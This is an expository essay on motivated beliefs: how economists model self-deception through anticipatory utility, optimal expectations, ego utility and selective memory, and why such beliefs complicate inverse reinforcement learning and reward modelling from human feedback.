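# Motivated beliefs and what they mean for learning people's preferences

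## What a motivated belief is and why it troubles preference learning

A motivated belief is one that a person holds, or holds more strongly, because they want to hold it. Psychologists and economists study such beliefs in health, politics, religion and people's opinions of themselves. Motivated beliefs also matter to machine learning, because many systems infer what people want from what they do, and people's actions depend on their beliefs. If people's wishes have shaped those beliefs, a system can misread their behaviour.

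Suppose a 35-year-old woman's father has Huntington disease, a hereditary brain disorder that causes involuntary movements, cognitive decline and psychiatric problems. Symptoms usually begin between 30 and 50, and death follows about twenty years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the faulty gene, and everyone who carries it eventually falls ill. A blood test, available since 1993, would show whether she carries it. A clinic offers her the test for free, but she declines. She continues to plan a long career, and when a friend asks, she puts her chance of carrying the gene at one in ten.

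Real people often behave like the fictional woman. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used a ten-year study of 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they joined. Fewer than 10% took it during the study. The others put their risk well below what clinical examination implied. Among untested people in whom an examiner saw unmistakable signs of the disease, the average self-estimate was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance that they carried the gene. People also acted on these beliefs. Those who knew they were carriers were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they were not, while those who were uncertain retired at the non-carriers' rate rather than at a rate in between.

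A low estimate could be an honest mistake rather than a motivated belief. An honest mistake is a false belief that comes from limited evidence or faulty reasoning and does not depend on what the person wants. The woman may have misremembered what a doctor told her about inheritance, in which case a leaflet would correct her. Brain damage from Huntington disease could also explain a low estimate. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, pointed out that the disease damages brain circuits that support awareness of one's own deficits. Patients who overrate their own abilities can rate other people's accurately, and some fail to notice their symptoms even though they know they carry the gene. In the data that Oster and colleagues collected, the share of people reporting zero risk was highest among those with the most visible symptoms. Brain damage explains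 this more easily than wishful thinking that weakens as evidence mounts. It is a less likely explanation for a 35-year-old woman without symptoms, but still possible, since unawareness can begin years before diagnosis. An observer who hears only "one in ten" cannot tell which explanation is correct.

One reason someone might want a false belief is that holding a belief can itself be satisfying or distressing, apart from what happens in the world. This is called belief-based utility ("utility" is the economists' word for how good or bad something is for a person). If two women both stay healthy to 80, but one spent forty years expecting to get a disease, her life was worse than the other's.

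### Belief, evidence and choice

Economists use "belief" narrowly. In *Thoughts and Players*, Molnar and Loewenstein (2022) define a belief as the subjective probability that a person attaches to an outcome or a state of the world. This probability measures how confident the person is, so someone who assigns 0.5 to carrying a gene is as confident of it as of a fair coin landing heads.

Bayes' rule gives the degree of belief a person should have after seeing new evidence:

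P(carrier | evidence) = P(evidence | carrier) × P(carrier) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose the woman reaches 50 with no symptoms and, for illustration, that half of all carriers have symptoms by that age. Of 100 people born with her risk, 50 are carriers, and 25 of those are still well at 50. The 50 non-carriers are all healthy. So 25 of the 75 healthy people carry the gene, and her probability of carrying it has dropped from one half to one third. Oster and colleagues note that the risk does fall as people age without symptoms. A healthy 50-year-old who puts her risk at one third may therefore not be fooling herself.

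The one-third figure is an example of a Bayesian benchmark, the belief that probability theory prescribes for a given prior belief and given evidence. At 35, with most of the dangerous years still ahead, the benchmark is not far below one half, and the arithmetic below uses 0.5. An estimate of one in ten is far too low. Her case is unusually clear because the laws of inheritance supply the prior. Where nothing supplies it, economists accept a wide range of beliefs as rational, because the usual definition requires only internal consistency. *Rationality of Belief* gives the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world, and who meets this definition if his beliefs are consistent with one another.

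In the standard theory, people choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by the probability they assign to it. Suppose a plan built around a long career is worth 10 to the woman if she is free of the gene and 0 if she carries it, while a plan built around early retirement is worth 6 either way. If she assigns probability p to carrying the gene, the long-career plan has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), which exceeds 6 only when p is below 0.4. At the benchmark of 0.5, its expected utility is 5, so she should plan to retire early. At her own estimate of 0.1, it is 9, so she should plan for a long career.

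Her refusal is odd given the same numbers. If she took the test first, she could choose the long plan after good news and early retirement after bad news, for an average of (10 + 6) ÷ 2 = 8. Without the test, the best she can do at p = 0.5 is 6. In the standard theory, free information can be useless but not harmful, because a person can always ignore it.

### How a machine learns what people want

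A preference learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. It usually produces a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number representing how much people want it.

One form of preference learning is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the program finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and older, related work in econometrics. Researchers in both fields assume that people choose to maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will do. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know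 of learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Nobody behaves perfectly, so these models usually allow for noise. A common version makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(α × expected utility). When α is zero, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, they pick the best action more reliably. Even without noise, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

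Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the other form, starts from judgments instead of actions, and developers use it to train chatbots. People see two replies and pick the better one. A reward model then gives each reply a score R, fitted so that

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) ÷ (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. A reply that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, only differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every reply's score would not change any probability. Ratings can replace comparisons. In a second stage, described in *RIVAL* (2025), developers adjust the language model so that its replies earn high scores.

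It is easy to read too much into these scores. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the fitted reward stands for whatever aspects of a reply the annotator was using to judge it. Suppose the woman at risk prefers a reply that calls her chances excellent. She may prefer it because she thinks it is true or because it is a relief to read, but the comparison records the same click either way.

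### The assumption that beliefs and desires are separate

The expected-utility formula takes probabilities and utilities as separate inputs, and most preference learners also keep them separate. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treat a person's preferences as unknown and how the environment works as known in their basic problem. In practice, this means assuming the person has the correct probabilities and then solving for the utilities.

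In the woman's case, the learner observes that she chooses the long career and assumes that she believes p = 0.5. Early retirement is worth 6 to her, so under that assumption her choice makes sense only if a long career in good health is worth more than 12. Its true value to her is 10, so the learner has mistaken a hopeful belief for a stronger taste for work.

An obvious fix is to allow for the person having false beliefs about the world. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers beliefs, utilities and certain biases together. In one example, someone walks past other restaurants towards a noodle shop that is closed. The learner can infer that this person loves noodles and doesn't know the shop is closed, where a cruder learner would conclude that the person enjoys long walks or acts at random. For the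 woman at risk, such a learner could include the hypothesis that she believes p = 0.1, and with that belief her career plan fits the true value of 10.

This works for honest mistakes, but Evans and colleagues gave beliefs and utilities independent priors, so before seeing any behaviour, the learner treats what a person wants as no guide to what that person believes. Motivated beliefs violate this assumption. If the woman's estimate is low because she dreads the disease, the estimate is evidence of her dread, and a learner that attributes it only to her information ignores that evidence. Her estimate might also rise towards one half if a cure appeared tomorrow, although neither her genes nor her evidence had changed. A learner that had recorded 0.1 as a fixed fact about her would then predict her next choices badly.

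*Priors and Desires* formalizes this by making beliefs a function of payoffs. In its example, the weather affects someone who goes on a picnic but not someone who stays at home, so an optimist who decides to go becomes more confident of sunshine, while one who stays at home does not. Because choices and beliefs depend on each other, a learner has no fixed set of probabilities to use when it solves for the person's utilities.

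Behavioural evidence alone never separated beliefs from preferences very securely. The appeal of a bet on good health depends on the probability of good health multiplied by what the winnings would be worth in that state, so a low probability and a low value can lead to the same choice. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution needs evidence about preferences beyond choices. Asking people what they believe is one way to get more evidence, but when a belief is motivated, even a sincere answer doesn't show how much of it reflects evidence and how much reflects hope.

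Researchers are also relaxing the assumption of near-optimal behaviour in other ways. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who start out choosing badly and improve with experience. Their work is an advance in learning novices' preferences, but it helps less with someone who refuses the test she would learn from.

### How economists came to treat beliefs as things people want

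Economists did not always separate beliefs from desires. Molnar and Loewenstein point out that when Jeremy Bentham listed the sources of pleasure and pain in the eighteenth century, most of the entries were mental: reputation, memory, imagination, expectation. The narrower view that information matters only as a means to better decisions took hold around the middle of the twentieth century, partly because goods have prices and beliefs do not. *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2004) describes a person in models built on this view as "emotionally neutral" towards her own beliefs.

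George Akerlof and William Dickens broke with this in 1982, in what Eliaz and Spiegler describe as probably the first model of its kind. They assumed that people have preferences over their beliefs as well as over states of the world, and that people have some control over what they believe, partly because they can choose sources likely to confirm what they want to believe. They applied the model to industrial safety. Workers in a dangerous trade who took precautions would have to keep thinking about accidents, so they may persuade themselves that the work is safe and go without protection, which makes them feel better but puts them at greater risk.

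Thomas Schelling's essay *The Mind as a Consuming Organ* (1988) opens with the death of Lassie, the television dog. Millions of viewers wept, though nearly all of them knew that the dog who played Lassie was alive and well. Schelling argues that people do much of their consuming by thinking, and that the thoughts don't have to be true to have their effect.

None of this explained how a person could believe something for the pleasure of it, and psychologists had been arguing over whether anybody does. In the 1970s, critics showed that they could explain the supposed evidence without any motive. For example, someone who expects to succeed, based on past experience, can reasonably blame a failure on bad luck. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed a mechanism. She distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a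 particular one. People use ordinary reasoning for both, but a person who wants a particular conclusion searches memory for facts and rules that favour it, without noticing that the search is lopsided. People who want to believe they will do well academically, for instance, may recall more of their past successes than of their failures. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and strong contrary arguments often prevent this. On this account, the woman has a lot of room to believe what she wants while she has a 50% risk and no symptoms, but would have very little after a positive test.

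*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) combined these strands into the framework that much of the economic literature now uses. It treats beliefs as goods that people consume and assets they invest in, and separates the question of why people want certain beliefs from the question of how they keep them. *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (Bénabou, 2015) had called these the demand side and the supply side, and illustrated them with Huntington disease.

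On the demand side, some beliefs feel better than others. Some are also useful, as when confidence helps a person persevere with a hard project or convince other people. The woman's hopeful estimate could both spare her dread and keep her working at a career that might otherwise seem pointless.

Bénabou and Tirole describe three strategies people use to keep such beliefs. Strategic ignorance is avoiding sources that may hold bad news, and declining the test is a clear example. Reality denial is failing to revise a belief properly after bad news arrives, as when the woman starts dropping things and blames tiredness. In self-signaling, people act in ways that they later read as evidence about themselves. She might train for a marathon partly to have proof that nothing is wrong with her.

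Bénabou and Tirole also list signs that distinguish motivated beliefs from mechanical errors. Motivated beliefs lean in whatever direction serves the person, which can change with the situation. Intelligence does not protect against them. In work by Dan Kahan and colleagues that they cite, the people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions but more on charged ones such as gun control. Challenging a motivated belief also tends to provoke anger, whereas someone who had merely miscalculated would have no reason to mind. These signs are useful in an experiment, where a researcher can vary the stakes and observe how the belief changes. A preference learner with only a record of one woman's career decisions and one refused test has much less evidence to use.

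Even if the learner could tell that her belief was motivated, it would still have to decide how to treat it. One option is to treat her one-in-ten estimate as an error, substitute the benchmark, and advise her to plan for early retirement and take the test. The other is to treat the belief as something she has chosen for peace of mind, even though it leads to worse decisions. Oster and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They explain their data with a model of "optimal expectations", in which people weigh the comfort of a hopeful belief against the harm of acting on it, and conclude that a person who avoids the test need not be making a mistake. Bénabou and Tirole are more cautious, because in their account self-deception serves a purpose but can still leave the person worse off. A system that helps the woman with her savings still has to choose a number for her risk, since early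 retirement is the better plan at 0.5 and the long career is better at 0.1.

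## How looking forward gives beliefs a value of their own

If the woman at risk of Huntington disease is not making a mistake, her low estimate must give her some benefit that makes up for planning badly. Relief from dread is the obvious candidate. Anticipatory utility is belief-based utility from looking forward to, or dreading, future outcomes. Dread can be so strong that people waiting for an electric shock will pay to shorten the wait, as Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) note in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. The shock hurts as much either way, so they are paying for less dread.

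Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, built such feelings into expected utility theory. In their model, a person cares about both outcomes and how she feels while she waits for them, which depends on the probabilities she assigns. People can therefore change their minds without learning anything new. Someone may plan in January to sell her shares in June because expecting to be out of the market makes her worry less during the spring. By June she has already had that benefit, and she may prefer to keep the shares. People in the model cannot choose what to believe, so this investor can calm herself only by acting to make her future safer.

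### The pleasure of thinking well of oneself

Beliefs about oneself can be pleasant too. Köszegi (2006), in *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice*, calls this pleasure ego utility. His example is a person who works in a record shop and wonders whether she could run one. In each of two periods she chooses between a safe option that pays 0 and an ambitious option that pays 1 if she succeeds and −1 if she fails. Her total utility is

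w × u(F₁) + x₁ + w × u(F₂) + x₂

x₁ and x₂ are what she earns in each period, and F₁ and F₂ are her beliefs about her own ability. The function u equals 1 if she thinks she is good enough for the ambitious option to make financial sense, and 0 otherwise. The weight w measures how much she cares about thinking she is good enough.

Before she decides, she can collect as much free information about her ability as she likes, and she interprets all of it by Bayes' rule. People in her position still end up overconfident because of when they stop looking. If they think they aren't good enough, they have good reason to continue, since more evidence might raise their opinion of themselves and might also improve their decision. Once they think they are good enough, they may stop to avoid losing that pleasant belief.

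Suppose that average ability is just enough to break even when running a shop, and that we score this level as zero. Out of 100 people, 80 might stop gathering evidence with an estimate of +1, while the other 20 continue and conclude that they are at −4. The estimates average zero, as Bayes' rule requires, yet 80 people think they could run a shop. Each of the 80 believes what her evidence supports. Her motive affected only how much evidence she gathered, so comparing her belief with the Bayesian benchmark would not reveal it.

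Ego utility can also make people act with less confidence than they have. Running a shop reveals more about business talent than working in one, so a woman who believes she would succeed may remain an employee to avoid finding out. In Köszegi's model, as w grows without limit, average overconfidence rises but the probability of choosing the ambitious option falls to zero. If she does open a shop and performs so badly that she loses her good opinion of herself, she may keep running it at a loss in the hope of regaining that opinion. Köszegi thinks the same motive could explain why employees, most of whom rate themselves well above comparable colleagues, tend to dislike performance pay.

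### Optimal expectations

Köszegi's decision makers can influence their beliefs only through the evidence they collect. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, removed that limit and asked which beliefs would make a person happiest over her whole life. She can hold almost any beliefs, provided that her probabilities add up to one and she does not believe in the impossible. For example, she can be sure that she will win a lottery as long as she has a ticket.

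The model has three parts. First, a person chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities she believes. Second, she gets anticipatory utility from those same probabilities, so optimism feels good, but she cannot enjoy expecting to be rich while saving as if she expected to be poor. Third, her beliefs are the ones that maximise her average well-being, calculated with the true probabilities because those determine how her life will turn out.

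With two periods, one for looking forward and one for living with the result, well-being is

W = ½ Ê[u(c)] + ½ E[u(c)]

where c is what she ends up with and u(c) is its utility. Ê is the average by her own probabilities and E is the average by the true ones. (Brunnermeier and Parker also multiply both terms by a discount factor, which makes no difference here.) Her beliefs enter the first term directly. They affect the second only through the action she takes.

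For example, at the benchmark of 0.5, the woman at risk plans for early retirement, looks forward to 6 and gets 6, so W is 6. At her own estimate of 0.1, she plans for a long career and looks forward to 9, although its true average is 5. That makes W = ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 7, so she is better off with the false belief. She would do better still by denying the risk altogether, which gives W = ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, because once she has chosen the long career, more optimism doesn't lower its true average.

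If falling ill in mid-career without savings were worth −10 to her instead of 0, the long career would be worth 0 on average, and even complete denial would bring W only to 5. She would be better off with an estimate high enough to make her retire early, which still gives 6. The model's central prediction is that people hold comforting beliefs when those beliefs do them little harm and give them up when a wrong decision would do them a lot of harm.

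### Why a little optimism is cheap

With only two plans to choose from, the woman's optimism does all its harm at the point where it makes her switch. Often people can adjust by degrees, and then a small bias typically does more good than harm. Suppose she can retire at any age. At the best age, working one month longer makes almost no difference, just as one step from the top of a rounded hill barely takes a walker downhill. But even a slightly brighter outlook brings some pleasure. Economists call the gain "first-order" because it grows in proportion to the bias, and the loss "second-order" because it grows with the square of the bias.

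Suppose a bias of size b adds b to her anticipatory utility but lowers her utility by 5b² through worse decisions. With a bias of 0.01, she gains 0.01 and loses 0.0005. Her net gain is largest at a bias of 0.1, where she gains 0.1 and loses 0.05. At 0.2, the loss equals the gain.

Brunnermeier and Parker prove the point for an investor who divides one unit of wealth between a safe asset, which returns R, and a risky one, which returns R + Z. The size of Z depends on which state of the world, s, comes about. If she puts a share α into the risky asset, she ends up with R + αZₛ. Her best share, given her own probabilities π̂ₛ, satisfies

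Σ π̂ₛ u′(R + αZₛ) Zₛ = 0

where u′ is the value to her of a little more money. Now let her move some probability from a bad state to a good one. Her beliefs are optimal when

½ (u_good − u_bad) = −½ Σ πₛ u′(R + αZₛ) Zₛ × (change in α per unit of probability moved)

The left side is the extra pleasure of expecting the good state. The right side is the harm from the change in her portfolio, measured with the true probabilities πₛ. If she starts from accurate beliefs, π̂ₛ equals πₛ, and the first equation makes the sum on the right zero. The left side is still positive, so accurate beliefs cannot be the best ones.

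She therefore overrates whatever portfolio she holds. When the risky asset earns more than the safe one on average, she either buys more of it than a realist would or bets against it. Betting against it can be the better choice, despite the lower average return, if it gives her more to look forward to.

The same reasoning implies a taste for lotteries. Suppose an asset usually loses a little, very occasionally pays a fortune, and loses money on average. A realist would bet against it. But the jackpot is already so unlikely that someone betting against it can barely improve her prospects by believing it even less likely, while a buyer can improve hers a lot by believing it more likely. If the payoff is lopsided enough and her utility has no upper limit, the investor buys, even though she may avoid ordinary risks. Brunnermeier and Parker point to horse racing, where bets at longer odds return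 less on average, and to lottery bonds like the Swedish government's, which pay large coupons to a few randomly selected holders.

### A market in which nobody is right

Brunnermeier and Parker also worked out what happens when identical investors with such beliefs trade with each other. In their example, an asset pays 1.2 with probability 0.75 and 0.4 with probability 0.25, for an average of 1. If everyone had accurate beliefs, the price would be 1 and nobody would hold the asset or bet against it.

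With optimal expectations, everyone would want to bet against it at that price, because the unlikely outcome is a crash and hoping for it gives more pleasure. At a much lower price, everyone would want to buy. The market balances at 0.986. The true chance of the good payoff is 0.75. At this price, 78% of investors are optimistic, put the chance at 0.82, and invest 19% of their wealth in the asset. The other 22% are pessimistic, put the chance at 0.38, and bet 67% of their wealth against it.

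Both groups are equally well off, and both are hopeful about their own bets, including the investors who are pessimistic about the asset. They started with the same tastes and information, so two people in this model can disagree without either knowing something the other doesn't.

In another application, people overestimate their future income, spend too much early in life and, on average, end up disappointed. The bias again depends on how much harm it does. People whose income is only slightly risky turn down fairly priced insurance because they expect to earn more than it would pay. When income is risky enough, people are better off with more realistic beliefs, so they buy insurance.

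### A formula for self-deception

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, bad decisions are the only thing that restrains optimism. Engelmann and colleagues add a mental cost of believing against the evidence, which leads to a formula simple enough to work by hand. In their first experiment, a person briefly sees one of two patterns, and one of the two may be followed by an electric shock. Let p be the probability of the shock pattern that her evidence supports, and p̂ the probability she persuades herself to believe. Three parts of her utility depend on p̂:

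- Her expected winnings from an accuracy incentive, a payment for reporting a correct belief, are ½(1 + 2p p̂ − p̂²) × M. M is the size of the prize, and this term is highest when p̂ equals p.
- Her dread lowers her utility by σ × p̂ × q × Z. Z is how bad the shock is, q is the chance that it comes if the shock pattern is there, and σ is how strongly she feels things in advance.
- The effort of self-deception costs her λ × (p − p̂)², where λ is how hard it is to depart from the evidence.

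The shock itself will hurt too, but her belief doesn't make it any more or less likely, so it has no effect on the choice. At the best p̂, a small change in belief brings no further gain:

M(p − p̂) + 2λ(p − p̂) − σqZ = 0

Rearranging gives

p̂ = p − σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ)

The fraction is how much she underestimates the danger. With σqZ = 1, λ = 3 and M = 4, it is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.10, so if her evidence supports 0.5, she believes 0.4. If M rises to 14, the fraction falls to 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05, and she believes 0.45.

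| Case | σqZ | λ | M | Shift in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Larger accuracy incentive | 1 | 3 | 14 | 0.05 |
| Clearer evidence | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Worse outcome | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.20 |

Higher stakes can therefore either reduce or increase wishful thinking. People should see more clearly when being wrong has worse consequences, but deceive themselves more when the outcome they fear is worse. Ambiguity should also increase wishful thinking, because Engelmann and colleagues assume that λ is smaller when the evidence is less clear. In their experiments, ambiguity did increase wishful thinking, but larger losses had no significant effect, and larger prizes reduced it only in a task where effort could improve the evidence.

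An observer usually doesn't know p, the belief that the evidence alone would have produced. Engelmann and colleagues avoid the need to know it by changing which pattern brings the shock. A person's belief in the correct answer is below p by the size of the shift when that answer means a shock, and above p by the same amount when it means safety. Subtracting the first belief from the second removes p and leaves twice the shift, or 0.20 at the starting values.

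Nobody can do this with the woman at risk, because her feared outcome is always the same. Her p is known to be 0.5, and q is 1 for any carrier, so her shift is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. But a dread (σqZ) of 4 with a resistance (M + 2λ) of 10 gives the same shift as a dread of 2 with a resistance of 5. So we can't tell from the shift alone whether she was very frightened or found it easy to fool herself.

Other models penalize self-deception differently. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) models people who interpret information optimistically because they get utility from their beliefs. They may hold only "plausible" beliefs, which the available evidence does not obviously contradict. The penalty for distorting beliefs is related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the penalty is proportional to this divergence, a person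 multiplies the odds of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with how much she wants it, and she never rules out a possible outcome.

*Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) proves that chosen beliefs lean towards desirable outcomes for a much wider class of cost functions, and that optimists with such beliefs act as if they enjoy risk. Under some of these cost functions, a person gives a bad outcome a probability of exactly zero, which the paper calls "cognitive censoring". This would fit the people at risk of Huntington disease who said there was no chance they carried the gene, although brain damage may explain some of their answers.

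### Whether anybody chooses a belief

The most natural objection is that people don't choose their beliefs. The woman can't simply decide to think her risk is one in ten, and if she could, she would remember doing so. Worse, she would have to know the true probability before she could find the best false belief.

Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is "hard-wired and subconscious". People do not know that their beliefs are biased and cannot work backwards from them to the truth. One possible mechanism is that people start out too hopeful ("This paper will be easy to write") and then spend scarce mental effort checking their hopes, checking harder when more is at stake. In lecture slides also titled *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2006) add that upbringing may shape people's prior beliefs, and that the model needs to hold only "as if" people were optimising.

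This answers the objection that the model describes something nobody experiences. Some part of the mind must still respond to the true odds, though, and Brunnermeier and Parker admit that their account of the brain is speculative. They support it by noting that weather forecasters and professional odds-makers, who have a lot to lose from bias, make very accurate predictions. Köszegi avoids the problem by having his decision makers choose only when to stop gathering evidence, which people plainly can do. He grants that self-delusion may exist but thinks people's capacity for it is limited. He keeps Bayes' rule so that any bias in his results must come from ego utility alone.

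A second worry is that people with false beliefs should lose out to people with true ones. Brunnermeier and Parker answer that the agents in their model are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias, because they become more realistic as mistakes become more harmful. They add that some environments reward risk-taking, and that happiness is linked to better health.

The lack of any mental penalty in their model causes more trouble. Gollier and Muermann (2009), in *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment*, point out that a person with only one available action would adopt the most optimistic beliefs possible, since those beliefs could not lead to a worse decision. The economist Ran Spiegler showed that the model also lets irrelevant options change people's choices, an objection Chen (2013) summarises in *Optimistic versus Pessimistic*.

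Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman can decline to bet, which is worth 0, or take a bet with an even chance of winning 1 or losing 2.8. If she is certain of winning, looking forward to the win gives her an anticipatory utility of 1, while the bet actually loses 0.9 on average. W, the average of 1 and −0.9, is 0.05, so she bets. Now suppose she is also offered a second bet, with an even chance of winning 2 or losing 20. If she were still certain of winning, she would take this larger bet, which loses 9 on average. To stay with the small bet, she must keep her confidence below about 95%. That cuts her anticipatory utility to about 0.79, which is too little to make up for the average loss of 0.9. She therefore declines both bets, although she would have taken the small one if the larger one had not been offered.

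Brunnermeier and Parker anticipated part of this criticism. They describe their model as "frictionless" and say that it could include penalties for beliefs that stray too far from reality. The mental cost λ is one such penalty. Spiegler also complained that their agents never avoid information, so the original model cannot explain why the woman refuses the test.

### When fear of disappointment favours pessimism

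High hopes also make bad news hurt more. A worker who receives a $5,000 bonus is pleased if she expected nothing and upset if she expected $10,000. Psychologists use the term "defensive pessimism" for keeping one's expectations low to protect against disappointment. If people cared only about avoiding disappointment, everyone would expect the worst.

Gollier and Muermann combine the two motives. Their decision maker savours a good outcome beforehand and compares the result with her expectation afterwards, and she picks the expectation that makes her best off overall. The more weight she puts on savouring, the higher she sets it. A long wait leaves more time for savouring, so her expectations should fall as the result approaches. They also argue that their model fits investors better than Brunnermeier and Parker's. Many households own no shares, which is hard to explain if people are systematically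 too hopeful about risky investments. In Gollier and Muermann's model, investors take less risk than standard theory predicts.

Chen reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that losses hurt more than equal gains please. In his model, people are too optimistic when the true chance of success is above a certain cut-off, and too pessimistic when it is below. To see why, suppose that a person who raises her hopes by one unit gets 1 unit of pleasure now. Later, her higher hopes reduce the joy of success by 1 unit or increase the pain of failure by 2 units, and she gives later feelings three-quarters of the weight of present ones. If success has an 80% chance, her expected loss is 0.75 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.9 units, which is less than the pleasure she gets now, so she is better off raising her hopes. At 50%, the expected loss is 1.125 units, so she is better off expecting little.

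Some evidence supports the prediction about timing. In an experiment by Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez (1996), which Chen describes, students predicted their exam scores a month before the exam and then several times between the exam and the results. Their forecasts started too high and ended too low. Part of the drop may have come from students knowing more about how the exam went after sitting it, but better information would explain a return to accuracy better than a swing to pessimism.

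This suggests that the at-risk woman's estimate may not stay at one in ten. If she agreed to a test, she might become much more pessimistic in the days before the result, even with no new evidence about her genes.

Engelmann and colleagues accept that people may also brace themselves for bad news, which is known as defensive pessimism. In an extension of their model, a shock hurts less if the person expected it, which gives her a motive to expect it and counteracts wishful thinking. An experiment measures the net effect of the two motives. In their own data, wishful thinking outweighed defensive pessimism when people faced shocks or losses, but people were pessimistic when the same kind of task offered gains.

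## Useful overconfidence and selective memory

A hopeful belief can be useful even if it brings no pleasure, because confidence helps people persevere and persuade others. Someone who values the belief for this reason wants it as a means to other goals, whereas someone who enjoys looking forward to good health wants the belief for its own sake.

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) models how confidence helps people motivate themselves. In the model, people have weak willpower. A person weighs work and its reward evenly while both are in the future, but once the work has to be done now, she counts the later reward at only a fraction, β, of its value. She therefore makes sensible plans and later abandons them.

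### Why someone might want to forget bad news

Suppose a young researcher may apply for a grant next month (the numbers here are invented). Winning would be worth 100 to her. She has a 90% chance of winning if her work is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak. Applying will take effort worth 35 if the month is quiet and 70 if it is busy. Her β is 0.8.

Today her supervisor reads her draft, which is equally likely to be weak or strong. He criticises weak work and says nothing about strong work. This time he criticises the draft, so her chance of success is 40% and applying is worth 40 on average. In a quiet month applying would take an effort of 35, which she considers worthwhile today. But when the month comes, she will count the reward as only 0.8 × 40 = 32, so she won't apply. If she had forgotten the criticism, she might have applied.

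Forgetting is also risky. If she thought her chance was 90%, she would value the reward at 72 and apply even in a busy month, spending 70 on something worth 40.

Setting the value of success to 1, and leaving aside ordinary discounting and any effort that forgetting takes, Bénabou and Tirole's condition for forgetting to pay is

∫ (θ_L − c) dΦ(c) > 0, for c from βθ_L to βθ(r)

Here θ_L is her true chance of success after bad news, c is the cost of the work, and Φ describes how likely each cost is. If she remembers no criticism, she will believe her chance is θ(r). The integral covers the costs at which forgetting leads her to do work she would otherwise have skipped. This is a gain when the cost is below θ_L, because the work is then worth doing, and a loss when the cost is above θ_L.

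If β is 1, the integral starts at θ_L and contains only losses, so a person with perfect willpower has no reason to forget. With a β of 0.8, the researcher's ideal belief would be her true chance divided by β, which is 50%. She would then count the reward as 40, which is what it is worth. This much overconfidence corrects for her weak will, but more would lead her into bad projects.

### Knowing that one's memory is selective

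She can't just set her belief at 50%, because she knows she tends to forget unwelcome facts. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who wrote down every fact that went against his theories as soon as he came across it, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than welcome ones.

In the model, people can lose memories but cannot invent them. If the researcher remembers no criticism next month, either there was none or she has forgotten it. Let q be the probability that there is no bad news, and λ the probability that she remembers bad news when she gets it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there really was no criticism is

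r = q ÷ (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

If she always remembers criticism, r is 1 and she believes her chance is 90%. If she always forgets it, r is 0.5, and she believes her chance is 65%, halfway between 40% and 90%.

At 65% she values the reward at 52, so she applies in a quiet month but not in a busy one. Because she distrusts her memory, forgetting gains her 5 in quiet months and does no harm in busy ones. If she normally remembers criticism and so trusts her memory, forgetting gains her 5 in a quiet month but loses her 30 in a busy one. She then does better to remember unless more than six months in seven are quiet.

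Either habit can therefore sustain itself in the same person. Bénabou and Tirole call this a "self-trap" because someone can be stuck with the worse habit. The forgetter loses out when the news is good. If her supervisor had no complaints, her confidence is still only 65%, so in a busy month she passes up an application worth 90 that would cost her 70.

People can protect their self-image by dwelling on praise, avoiding reminders of failure, or deciding that a critic has poor taste. They don't need to be able to delete memories at will. Bénabou and Tirole show that the main results hold even if people allow imperfectly for their own bias, as long as they are sufficiently aware of it. Someone unaware of this bias could easily fool herself.

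### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that overconfidence is socially useful because people who believe their own exaggerations don't have to fake anything, so they give fewer signs of lying. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this with 288 participants in Munich, who took a short intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by persuading other participants, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before any meetings, all participants privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two, with an incentive to be accurate.

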